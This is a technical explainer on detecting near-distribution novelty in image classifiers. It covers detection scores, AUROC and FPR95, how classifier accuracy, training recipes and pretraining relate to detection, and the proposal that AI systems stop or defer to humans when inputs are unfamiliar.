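# Does detecting near-distribution novelty depend on the quality of a model's representation?

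## What is near-distribution novelty, and how is its detection measured?

An image classifier gives every picture a label from a fixed list of categories, even when the picture shows something that isn't on the list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to catch such pictures by deciding whether each input comes from outside the range of data that the system should handle. Near-distribution novelty occurs when an input from outside that range closely resembles something on the list.

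In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18, a standard small image network, to tell apart aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs and ran a widely used detector that measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In a plot of the representations, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats. The training task did not require the network to separate them, because fur and a face, which dogs also have, would be enough to tell a cat from a truck.

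This failure matters for one idea about how to make AI systems safe. Designers cannot train a system on every situation it will meet. The stopping proposal is that a system without broad understanding can still be safe if it detects unfamiliar inputs and then stops or asks for help. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, describe the response as a conservative fallback policy or a deferral to human judgment. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) has two examples, a chatbot that replaces its answer with a message declining to comment and a self-driving car that comes to a controlled stop. The attraction is that detection looks like the easier job. A car need not identify the object in the road to brake for it; it only has to register that the object is none of the things it can identify. (The proposal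 also assumes that a safe way to stop exists. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) points out that a car without a steering wheel cannot hand over to a sleeping passenger.)

The dog example raises the objection that perhaps a system can notice novelty close to the known only if it already draws the relevant distinctions, in which case the detector needs the understanding it was supposed to replace. An experiment in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) supports this objection more directly than the cat example, because it changes which distinctions a network learns while keeping the subject matter the same. One network learned 99 ordinary categories plus a single category for all dogs. On the same scale as before, detectors running on this network approached 0.8 for new kinds of object but fell to about 0.5, which is chance, for new breeds of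 dog. A second network learned the breeds as separate categories. In its internal representation, most of the unseen breeds fell into the gaps between the known ones and could be distinguished from them.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) explains this more generally by describing existing methods as relying on a "familiarity hypothesis": they detect novelty through the absence of familiar features. If a network has learned only the features of cats that dogs share, a dog lacks none of the familiar features, so these methods miss it. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) likewise attributes consistent misses to truly new features that the network's encoding does not capture well. These accounts do not settle where a network must get the distinctions it lacks. It might learn them through training far broader than its own task, and whether that would answer the objection or concede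 it depends on evidence about broad training.

### Known and novel, near and far

The known classes are the categories a system should handle, and a novel class is any category outside them. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) write $\mathcal{C}$ for the known classes and $\mathcal{U}$ for the unseen ones. A closed-set test uses only images from $\mathcal{C}$, and closed-set accuracy is the share of them that the system classifies correctly. In open-set recognition, the images come from $\mathcal{C} \cup \mathcal{U}$. The system must still classify each known image, and it must also score every image on whether it belongs to any class in $\mathcal{C}$.

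Vaze and colleagues distinguish open-set recognition from OOD detection because, in their view, OOD detection covers every kind of change in the data, down to low-level image statistics. Most of the field treats the two as one problem. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) attributes the difference largely to benchmark traditions, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) finds that the boundary has effectively disappeared in recent work. Results from either literature therefore bear on the same question, as long as the test uses new categories as its novelty.

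CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, has very likely seen pictures of almost any animal a tester might choose. Miyai and colleagues therefore define novelty for such models by the task, so an input is novel if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named, whatever the model saw earlier. A dog is novel to a classifier of cats, aeroplanes and trucks even if its network was once trained on a million dogs. Everything below uses this definition.

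A new category ("semantic shift") is also different from a changed appearance of an old one ("covariate shift"). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a driving system, which undergoes semantic shift when it meets its first bicycle and covariate shift when it drives familiar streets at night. Standard detection tests count only semantic shift as something to reject. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) write in *OpenOOD v1.5* that a blurry dog is still a dog, and a good classifier should recognise it. Detectors do not separate the two shifts very well. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading methods relied heavily on changed appearance even though they were meant to find new categories. Under the stopping proposal, a system with such a detector would wrongly halt for ordinary dogs in fog and wrongly carry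 on past an unknown species in good light.

Novel inputs are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the known classes and far-OOD if they plainly do not. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a widely used benchmark suite, builds near sets in which only the category changes and far sets in which the look of the images also changes obviously. This works for small collections, but ImageNet-1K, the standard large one, has a thousand classes so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not say which new categories were close in meaning and which were distant. They grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. Citing the ImageNet grouping as evidence that near novelty is harder to detect would therefore be circular, and that evidence has to come from sets sorted by meaning.

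### From an image to a detection score

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, usually of several hundred numbers or more, called the representation or embedding. The final layer turns the embedding into one number per known class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The "internal description" in which dogs overlapped with cats was the embedding.

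Engineers seldom train the encoder from scratch. They first pretrain it on a large, general dataset, and may then fine-tune it on the smaller set of examples that defines the task. A pretrained encoder used without fine-tuning is called a frozen encoder. The two stages are worth separating because a fine-tuned network can still draw distinctions that it learned in pretraining rather than from the task's examples.

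A detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input and compares it with a threshold. Here a high score means "known", so the detector accepts inputs that score above the threshold and rejects the rest. Three scores recur in the evidence.

The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the largest of them:

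$$p(y=c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}, \qquad s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(y=c \mid x).$$

The top probability alone is a poor measure of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. The top probability is still usable as a score because known inputs tend to get even higher values.

The maximum logit leaves out the normalisation:

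$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_c \, z_c.$$

Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits (9, 6, 5) and another (4, 1, 0). The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both images get an MSP of 0.94, while their maximum logits are 9 and 4. Vaze and colleagues prefer the maximum logit because novel images tend to produce embeddings of smaller magnitude, and the softmax discards much of that information. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues prefer it because an image of a known class can get a low MSP when another known class is similar. For example, a husky might get the logits (9, 8.8, 0) if the known classes include two similar breeds. Its MSP is then only 0.55, which suggests a novel image, even though the two high logits are strong evidence for a known breed. This happens often when many classes are similar. For a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, switching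 from MSP to maximum logit raised their average detection result from 76.0% to 85.8%. For the ten well-separated classes of CIFAR-10, it changed the result by 0.14 points.

The Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and works on the embeddings. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the recipe. First average the training embeddings of each known class $c$, which has $N_c$ images, to get its mean $\mu_c$. Then measure how embeddings spread around their own class means, pooling all $N$ training images into one shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

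$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}.$$

The score of a new input is minus its squared distance to the nearest class mean, with $\Sigma$ setting the unit of length in each direction:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

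(Fort and colleagues include a factor of one half, which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.) Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, which are uncorrelated, and the known data have variance 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. An input 2 units from the nearest mean along the first coordinate has a squared distance of $2^2/4 = 1$, while an input 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of $2^2/0.25 = 16$. The second distance is larger because known images often lie that far from the mean along the first coordinate but hardly ever along the second. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, describe the same operation as "whitening", in which rescaling the space once by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ turns the Mahalanobis distance into ordinary straight-line distance.

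The 0.537 on the dogs came from this score. MSP and the maximum logit would have depended on the same embeddings, since the final layer computes the logits from them.

### AUROC and FPR95

A detector can wrongly reject a known input or wrongly accept a novel one, and moving the threshold trades one error against the other. Researchers therefore report two summary figures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen known input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen novel one. It doesn't require choosing a threshold. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1, though papers often report AUROC as a percentage. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of novel inputs the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so lower is better.

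Ten invented scores are enough to compute both. Six known images score 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.89, 0.72 and 0.55. The table gives the scores of the four novel images.

| Score of novel image | Known images that score higher | Accepted at threshold 0.55? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 4 of 6 | yes |
| 0.60 | 5 of 6 | yes |
| 0.41 | 6 of 6 | no |
| 0.30 | 6 of 6 | no |

There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one known and one novel image. The known image scores higher in 4 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 21 of them, so AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the known images. With only six, that means all six, which puts the threshold at 0.55. That threshold also accepts two of the four novel images, so FPR95 is 50%.

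A single atypical known input can affect FPR95 much more than AUROC. If the lowest known score rises from 0.55 to 0.75, AUROC increases only slightly, to 22/24 or 0.917. But the threshold can now rise to 0.72, which excludes the image at 0.60 and halves FPR95 to 25%. This is because AUROC averages over all pairs, while FPR95 depends on the known inputs that look least typical. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC but an FPR95 too high for it to be reliable.

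Papers also differ on which group counts as "positive". Li and colleagues use the convention above, while Zhang and colleagues treat novel inputs as positive. Under the second convention, the threshold is set to catch 95% of novel inputs, and FPR95 is the share of known inputs wrongly rejected. In the original example, catching all four novel images means rejecting every image that scores up to 0.88, including two of the six known images, so FPR95 is 33% instead of 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that AUROC is the same under either convention, so it is safer to compare across papers.

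Neither figure reflects how rare novelty is. At the FPR95 threshold, a detector rejects 5% of known inputs. If one input in a thousand were novel, a system that stopped at every rejection would stop for about fifty known inputs for each novel one it received.

### The test pairs

Three pairings of known and novel images carry most of the evidence on near-OOD detection.

In the first, the known classes are those of CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. Its 100 classes include mammals, fish, flowers, household devices and vehicles. The novel images come from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers also reverse the pair, with CIFAR-10 supplying the known classes.

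The other two take the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K as known. SSB-hard is the difficult half of a benchmark that Vaze and colleagues built from a larger version of ImageNet, whose categories form a tree running from "animal" down through "mammal" to "elephant". For each candidate category, they added up the distances through the tree to every known class, then kept the thousand categories with the smallest totals, which contain 50,000 images in all. The version in Zhang and colleagues' suite has 980 categories and 49,000 images. NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", has only 5,879 images in 64 classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein introduced it in *In or Out?* (2023) after finding known objects in many of the older test sets, and they inspected every image themselves. One of their examples of a fine distinction is the northern elephant seal, which is novel because it is not a sea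 lion, an ImageNet class that differs from it in having external ears, among other things.

In tests on CIFAR images, near-distribution novelty has been much harder to detect than far. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, Fort and colleagues reported in 2021 that several methods came close to 99% AUROC when the novel images were street photographs of house numbers, from a set called SVHN. When the novel images came from CIFAR-10, the best published result was around 85%. This means that a random known image was ranked as more novel than a random novel one about 1% of the time in the far case and about 15% of the time in the near case. The gap remains with newer models. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that a detector built on CLIP, again with CIFAR-100 as the known set, reached 99.97% AUROC against handwritten digits but 84.19% against CIFAR-10, where FPR95 was 60%.

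Good methods show a contrast between near and far novelty, but it can disappear when the classifier is weak enough. *CORE* (2026) lists MSP results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 of 78.7% against CIFAR-10, 80.3% against house numbers and only 68.0% against handwritten digits, which resemble nothing among the known classes. An input that differs greatly in meaning from the known classes is therefore easy to reject only if the network and the score are both good enough. By 2021 the best of them could easily reject house numbers, but not CIFAR-10 images.

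## Do more accurate classifiers reject unknown classes better?

If a network can detect near novelty only through distinctions it already makes, then networks that classify the known classes better should also reject novel ones better. But higher accuracy could also make rejection worse, if a network achieves it by fitting its representation so tightly to the known classes that it assigns every input to one of them. Vaze and colleagues tested this and found that accuracy and detection rise together. Later comparisons with more networks and tighter controls have weakened that conclusion.

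### The original correlation

Vaze and colleagues started with a small convolutional network and six standard tests. In each test, they trained the network on some classes and held out others as novel. For CIFAR-10, the network learned six of the ten classes. In the hardest test, TinyImageNet, it learned 20 classes and then had to reject images from 180 others.

They trained the network in three ways. One was an ordinary classifier scored by MSP. Another was ARPL, a specialised method that learns a "reciprocal point" for each class to represent everything the class is not, and scores an image by its distance from these points. The last was ARPL with artificially generated "confusing samples" that stand in for novel classes. Across methods and datasets, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. (A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line,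 and 0 means no linear relationship.)

This figure probably overstates how much a better classifier would help, because it pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and held-out digits are easy to detect, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. This difference would produce a high correlation even if the three methods performed identically.

Their ImageNet comparison avoids the problem by keeping the same thousand known classes throughout. It covers several families of architecture, from older convolutional networks to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The correlation was 0.88 when the novel images came from the hard half of their benchmark and 0.63 when they came from the easy half. Within the ResNet family, whose members differ mainly in depth, it was 0.99 on the hard half and 1.00 on the easy one. (The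 vision transformer departed from the trend, but its pretraining had included the novel categories.)

Detection can be weak even when the correlation is near 1. A ResNet-50 with 78.8% accuracy reached an AUROC of only 72.8% on the hard half.

### Better training for a plain baseline

Networks from different families differ in many ways besides accuracy, so Vaze and colleagues also improved the training of one small network step by step on TinyImageNet, scoring it by the maximum logit throughout.

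| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger random distortions of the images | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 passes | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 |

These changes are standard ways to improve a classifier, and none of them involves novel images or a detection objective. Over the whole series, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.93.

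The result also weakened the case for specialised methods. Earlier papers had compared these methods with an ordinary classifier that scored 57.7% on TinyImageNet. Vaze and colleagues traced that score to networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. Their well-trained classifier beat the published baseline by an average of 15.6 points over the six tests, and it beat the best specialised methods on four of them. When they gave the specialised method ARPL with confusing samples the same improved training, its average came within 0.03 points of the plain classifier's. Newer methods are not far ahead on these tests. *SphOR* (2025) reports 84.1% on TinyImageNet against 83.0% for the plain classifier, and a lead of 0.3 to 2 points on the four other tests in the comparison.

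Detection doesn't improve in proportion to accuracy across the steps in the table, though. Moving from 100 to 200 passes added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 of AUROC, while warm-up and label smoothing added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.8 of AUROC. Nearly all of that gain came with label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability somewhat below 1 for the correct class. Label smoothing seems to have improved detection in some way other than by raising accuracy, so a training change could presumably also harm detection without lowering accuracy.

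### Why might accuracy and detection rise together?

Vaze and colleagues' main explanation is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $y$ the true class and $p$ the top probability, then

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the images that get a confidence of 0.8 have the right label. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is a "proper scoring rule", which means that with unlimited data the classifier that minimizes it is calibrated. A network that makes fewer errors on test images is presumably closer to that minimum, so it should be better calibrated and have low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. A classifier is always wrong about a novel image, so a better one should give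 novel images lower confidence.

The last step does not follow, because the probability in the definition is taken only over images of the known classes and so doesn't constrain the model's confidence on any other image. The network from the opening example could be perfectly calibrated on cats, aeroplanes and trucks and still call every dog a cat with 99% confidence. Calibration doesn't even guarantee useful scores within the known classes. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every image a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its MSP cannot distinguish one image from another.

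Calibration error also predicts detection performance poorly. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of the same network and found a Spearman correlation of −0.17 between calibration error and AUROC. (Spearman correlation uses only the rank order of the values.) Most of this weak correlation came from one group of networks that had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network resist small deliberate distortions.

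In an appendix, Vaze and colleagues give a second explanation, which concerns embeddings and seems more promising. If $f(x)$ is the embedding and $\mathbf{w}_j$ holds the final layer's weights for class $j$, the cross-entropy loss on an image of class $c$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbf{w}_c \cdot f(x) + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot f(x)\big).$$

When the network already classifies an image correctly, a longer embedding widens the gap between the correct logit and the rest, which lowers the loss. A long embedding is risky for an ambiguous image, because the loss is large if the embedding points towards the wrong class. Training therefore lengthens the embeddings of easy images and keeps those of hard images short. Vaze and colleagues tracked embedding lengths on CIFAR-10 and found that known and novel images started with similar lengths, but the embeddings of known images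 then grew much more. On this account, a stronger classifier lengthens the embeddings of known classes further, while those of novel images stay relatively short, like those of hard images.

This explanation still assumes that the network processes a novel image as a hard case, which may not hold for a dog that it cannot tell from a cat. But the explanation can be tested, because it predicts that a training method that raises accuracy without stretching the embeddings of known classes should weaken the link between accuracy and rejection of unknown classes.

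Part of the correlation is plain arithmetic. Because AUROC averages over pairs of images, it splits exactly according to whether the classifier labelled the known image correctly. With accuracy $a$,

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

For MSP, Krumpl and colleagues report an AUROC of 90.7% when the network classified the known images correctly and 67.7% when it misclassified them, since misclassified images, like novel ones, tend to get low confidence. If both figures stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 56% to 76% would add 4.6 points of AUROC because the network would misclassify fewer known images. It would be no better at telling novel images from the known images it gets right. The effect depends on the detector. GRAM, which uses statistics of the activations at many depths of the network, scored 89.7% in both cases.

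Some other measures, such as the open-set classification rate that many papers report beside AUROC, include accuracy more directly. This rate counts a known image as a success only if the system both accepts it and labels it correctly, so the area under its curve can never exceed closed-set accuracy, as *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out. A link between accuracy and this measure is therefore weak evidence that more accurate classifiers detect novelty better.

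### 525 ImageNet classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) ran a much larger comparison in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. They built a separate test for each of 525 publicly available classifiers to avoid a bias in an earlier test set, ImageNet-O. That set contains images chosen because they fooled one particular ResNet-50, and every other classifier Galil et al. tried did better on it than that network.

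Galil and colleagues started with the larger version of ImageNet and removed categories that duplicate, contain, fall within or share an object with a known class. From each remaining category they took 200 images, 150 to estimate its severity and 50 for testing. A category's severity for a given classifier is the average MSP over the 150 images, so it is high when the classifier is confidently wrong about the category. They sorted the categories by severity and slid a window of a thousand categories along the list. Eleven evenly spaced positions of the window gave levels 0 (the easiest thousand) to 10 (the hardest).

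Classifiers thus face different images at the same level, but Galil and colleagues show that they can still be compared fairly at the hardest level. Suppose classifier A does better on its own hardest thousand categories than B does on B's. A must do at least as well on B's categories as on its own hardest ones, so it also beats B on B's categories.

Over all 525 classifiers, accuracy and average AUROC had a Spearman correlation of 0.65. The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.73 at levels 0 to 8, higher than for any other property examined, such as the number of parameters. It fell at levels 9 and 10. At level 10, detection was close to chance for every classifier. Low scores are expected there because the level collects whatever each classifier finds hardest, and known objects hidden in some "novel" images may lower them further. But sorting and testing used different images, so bad luck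 with particular images cannot explain the low scores. The ranking of classifiers at level 0 had a correlation of only 0.38 with the ranking at level 10, so success with plainly different categories is weak evidence of success with the most confusing ones.

Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43. It would be easy to conclude that accuracy stops mattering once it is high, but a drop like this can occur without any change in the underlying relationship. Suppose AUROC rises with accuracy at a constant rate, plus some unrelated variation. Keeping only the most accurate classifiers shrinks the differences in accuracy and leaves the unrelated variation as large as before, so accuracy accounts for less of what remains. If $r$ is the original correlation and the spread of accuracy shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its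 former size, the new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

The top fifth of a normal distribution has a standard deviation about 0.47 times that of the whole. With $r = 0.65$, the formula gives a correlation of 0.37, which is within the range Galil and colleagues observed. The agreement is only rough because the accuracies of public classifiers aren't normally distributed, but restricted range could account for the entire drop.

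There are two reasons to suspect that this explanation is incomplete. First, detection correlated more strongly with in-distribution ranking, the probability that a classifier gives a correct prediction more confidence than an incorrect one, in the same top fifth. The correlation rose from between 0.4 and 0.5 among all classifiers to between 0.54 and 0.77 among the most accurate fifth, so these classifiers still differ in detection in a systematic way that accuracy does not capture. Second, the formula assumes that detection rises with accuracy at a constant rate, but Vaze and colleagues had already noticed that their trend looked less clear at very high accuracy. Settling the question requires networks that differ in accuracy for a known reason.

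### Training recipes that break the link

Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet, that differ only in training method. They ran 21 detectors on each network with eight sets of novel images, including SSB-hard and NINCO. Across all networks, detectors and image sets, the Spearman correlation between the networks' accuracy and the detectors' AUROC was 0.04.

That average conceals a rise and then a slight fall. Up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, 76.2%, the correlation was 0.38. The networks in this range were mostly products of adversarial training, which reduces accuracy, so even the rise comes largely from one unusual procedure. Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08. The differences between individual recipes are much larger than this suggests:

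| Training recipe | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 75.90 | 3.50 | 88.90 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 1.88 | 89.72 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 20.40 | 84.13 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 18.79 | 79.65 |
| timm D | 79.95 | 2.97 | 83.47 |
| timm A1 | 80.14 | 8.71 | 84.65 |
| timm A1h | 80.15 | 43.78 | 75.69 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 41.27 | 74.33 |

AugMix trains on blends of several distorted copies of one image. MixUp blends two different images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another. The last four rows are recipes from two public software libraries, timm and TorchVision. TorchVision 2 combines MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing with other techniques.

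AugMix and MixUp produce almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by more than five points, and those of A1 and A1h differ by nine. The timm D network is more accurate and better calibrated than the plainly trained network but detects novelty less well, so it is also a counterexample to the calibration argument. These AUROCs are averages over eight test sets, only two of which contain near-OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues saw the same rise and fall on those two, with smaller differences between networks.

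Their analysis of the embeddings fits the prediction from Vaze and colleagues' second explanation. MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 compress the representation progressively more, and the maximum logits of known images fall into a narrower range, which increases their overlap with those of novel images. This makes sense for MixUp, because if the correct answer for a blended image is 60% cat and 40% truck, an extreme logit for either class increases the loss.

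Whether a training recipe harms detection depends partly on the detector. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), MixUp lowered the average AUROC of MSP by 3.6 points and that of the energy score, a smoothed version of the maximum logit, by 15.3 points, but raised that of a detector based on distance to the nearest training embeddings by 2.5 points. The effect can also depend on the task. Label smoothing improved Vaze and colleagues' results on TinyImageNet, but *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) finds that it makes classifiers worse at the related task of declining inputs they would probably mislabel.

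The choice of score can even reverse which network looks better. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, give these average near-OOD results on SSB-hard and NINCO for three standard ImageNet classifiers, two of which (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T) are transformers:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.5% | 76.0% | 76.8% |
| Energy | 62.4% | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 79.0% | 55.4% | 75.2% |

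A different network ranks first on each score. Each network has only one closed-set accuracy, so no ranking by accuracy could match all three rows. Galil and colleagues also found that the effect of a score varied between networks. Using the maximum logit worsened detection for most of their 525 classifiers but improved it by 10.6% for the best one, a vision transformer. In Krumpl and colleagues' data, the particular combination of training recipe and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the recipe alone and 7% for the detector alone.

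In other kinds of test, too, methods that detect unknown classes better can be less accurate on known ones. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a training objective that gave much better detection of unknown network attacks than competing methods, but lower accuracy on known traffic. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) compares methods that adjust a classifier to corrupted images while it is in use. On the CIFAR benchmarks, methods designed for stable learning of the known classes had high accuracy but lower AUROC, while methods designed to separate out novel images tended to have higher AUROC but lower accuracy.

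Accuracy only partly explains how well a classifier detects unknown classes. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) attributes limits on detecting unknown seizure types to a classifier that labels only 55% to 74% of known seizures correctly, and weak classifiers do tend to be weak detectors. But with the same classifiers, and so the same accuracy, AUROC was 0.551 for MSP and 0.642 for energy.

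The correlation therefore justifies using accuracy as a rough predictor of detection, mainly among networks that share a training recipe and a detector, but it does not show that raising accuracy improves detection. The TorchVision 2 recipe, for example, raised accuracy by five points over plain training but lowered average AUROC by nearly fifteen. When both improve, a more likely explanation is that the network has learned better distinctions, which help it label known images and help a suitable detector reject novel ones. Under the stopping proposal, a system that is highly accurate on familiar inputs may still fail to stop at unfamiliar ones. Its designers would have to test the detector itself on novel inputs as close to the known classes as those it will meet in use.

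## Does broader pretraining improve near-OOD detection?

Training did not require the network in the opening example to separate dogs from cats, but an encoder pretrained on thousands of categories may already separate them before it is trained on the smaller task. If better distinctions improve detection, broad pretraining should help most where novel inputs closely resemble known ones. In 2021, Fort and colleagues used pretrained transformers to beat the best published near-OOD results by a wide margin. Because their experiments changed several things at once, only later work showed how much of the gain comes from breadth.

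### Fine-tuning a broadly pretrained transformer

Fort and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of vision transformers on CIFAR-100. The models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 categories. They then used the resulting embeddings to compute Mahalanobis distances. With CIFAR-10 as the novel set, AUROC rose from the previous best of 85% to 96%. With the two sets swapped, it reached 98.5%.

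Even an AUROC of 96% would mean many false alarms. Fort and colleagues count novel images as positive, so their FPR95 of 18.7% on this pair of datasets means that a detector set to catch 95% of novel images wrongly rejects almost one in five known images.

Fort and colleagues also made a rough estimate of human performance by having one author try the task. A program showed 20 images at a time, drawn at random from the two test sets, and the author clicked on those that belonged to a CIFAR-10 class. Three sessions in April 2021 covered 3,780 images and gave an average AUROC of 95.9%. They do not present this as the best a person could do, and it isn't directly comparable to the networks' 96%. The author treated CIFAR-10 as the known set, because ten classes are easier to remember than a hundred, and in that direction the best network scored 98.5%. The author could also answer only yes or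 no, which makes the AUROC the average of the share of known images accepted and the share of novel images rejected. A person who could express degrees of confidence might have scored higher. Some errors are probably unavoidable for anyone, since the images are tiny and a few labels are wrong, including that of a CIFAR-10 "cat" that is a fox.

The 11-point rise could simply reflect more accurate classifiers. Results for five networks, all fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, make that unlikely:

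| Network | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, Mahalanobis (%) | AUROC, MSP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 87.01 | 81.71 | 81.15 |
| BiT R101x3 | 91.55 | 90.10 | 83.69 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40 | 95.31 | 90.22 |
| ViT-B | 90.95 | 95.53 | 91.89 |
| ViT-B with a ResNet-50 front end | 91.71 | 96.23 | 92.08 |

BiT models are large ResNets, and MLP-Mixer processes image patches as a transformer does but with a simpler mechanism. The larger BiT is slightly more accurate than ViT-B, yet its AUROC is more than five points lower. Neither accuracy nor breadth of pretraining can therefore explain the transformer's advantage, because all five networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Despite this pretraining, the smaller BiT fell short of the old record of 85%. How much a detector gains from broad data evidently depends on the architecture, or on training details that differ between these families. The comparison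 also lacks a transformer without pretraining, so we cannot tell how much of the rise from 85% to 96% is due to breadth.

Fort and colleagues compared two encoders with different pretraining at nearly equal accuracy. They fine-tuned an encoder from DINO, a method that trains on images without labels, to 88.95% accuracy on CIFAR-100. They also fine-tuned the ordinary ViT-B, which was pretrained with labels, and stopped early at 88.71%. The AUROC was 88.8% for the DINO encoder and 93.1% for the ViT-B. They attribute the difference to supervision and describe both encoders as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but Li and colleagues list the DINO ViT-B/16 encoder as trained on ImageNet-1K. If that is the encoder used here, the two networks differed in the range of their pretraining images as well as in the use of labels, and either difference could be responsible. The result still shows that pretraining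 can affect detection even when accuracy is nearly equal.

### One labelled image per novel class

In some applications, designers can obtain a few examples of the novelty they expect. Fort and colleagues tested how much this helps by training a linear classifier on the embeddings, with one output for each of the $K$ known classes and one for each of the $O$ novel classes. Training used all the known images and a handful of novel ones, repeated often enough to balance the classes. The detection score was the total probability of the known classes:

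$$s(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} p(c \mid x).$$

Using one labelled image per novel class, ten images in all, raised AUROC from 96% to 98.7%, and using ten per class raised it to 99.5%. This suggests that the embeddings already separated most of the novel images from the known ones, and that the Mahalanobis distance gave too little weight to the directions that distinguished them. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 also helped. Without it, the same pretrained network reached only 88.7% with one image per class.

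This is a weaker test of the stopping proposal than it appears from the figures, because the examples came from the same classes used in the test. A designer who can't get images of every unexpected class in advance has a different problem.

### Bacteria discovered later

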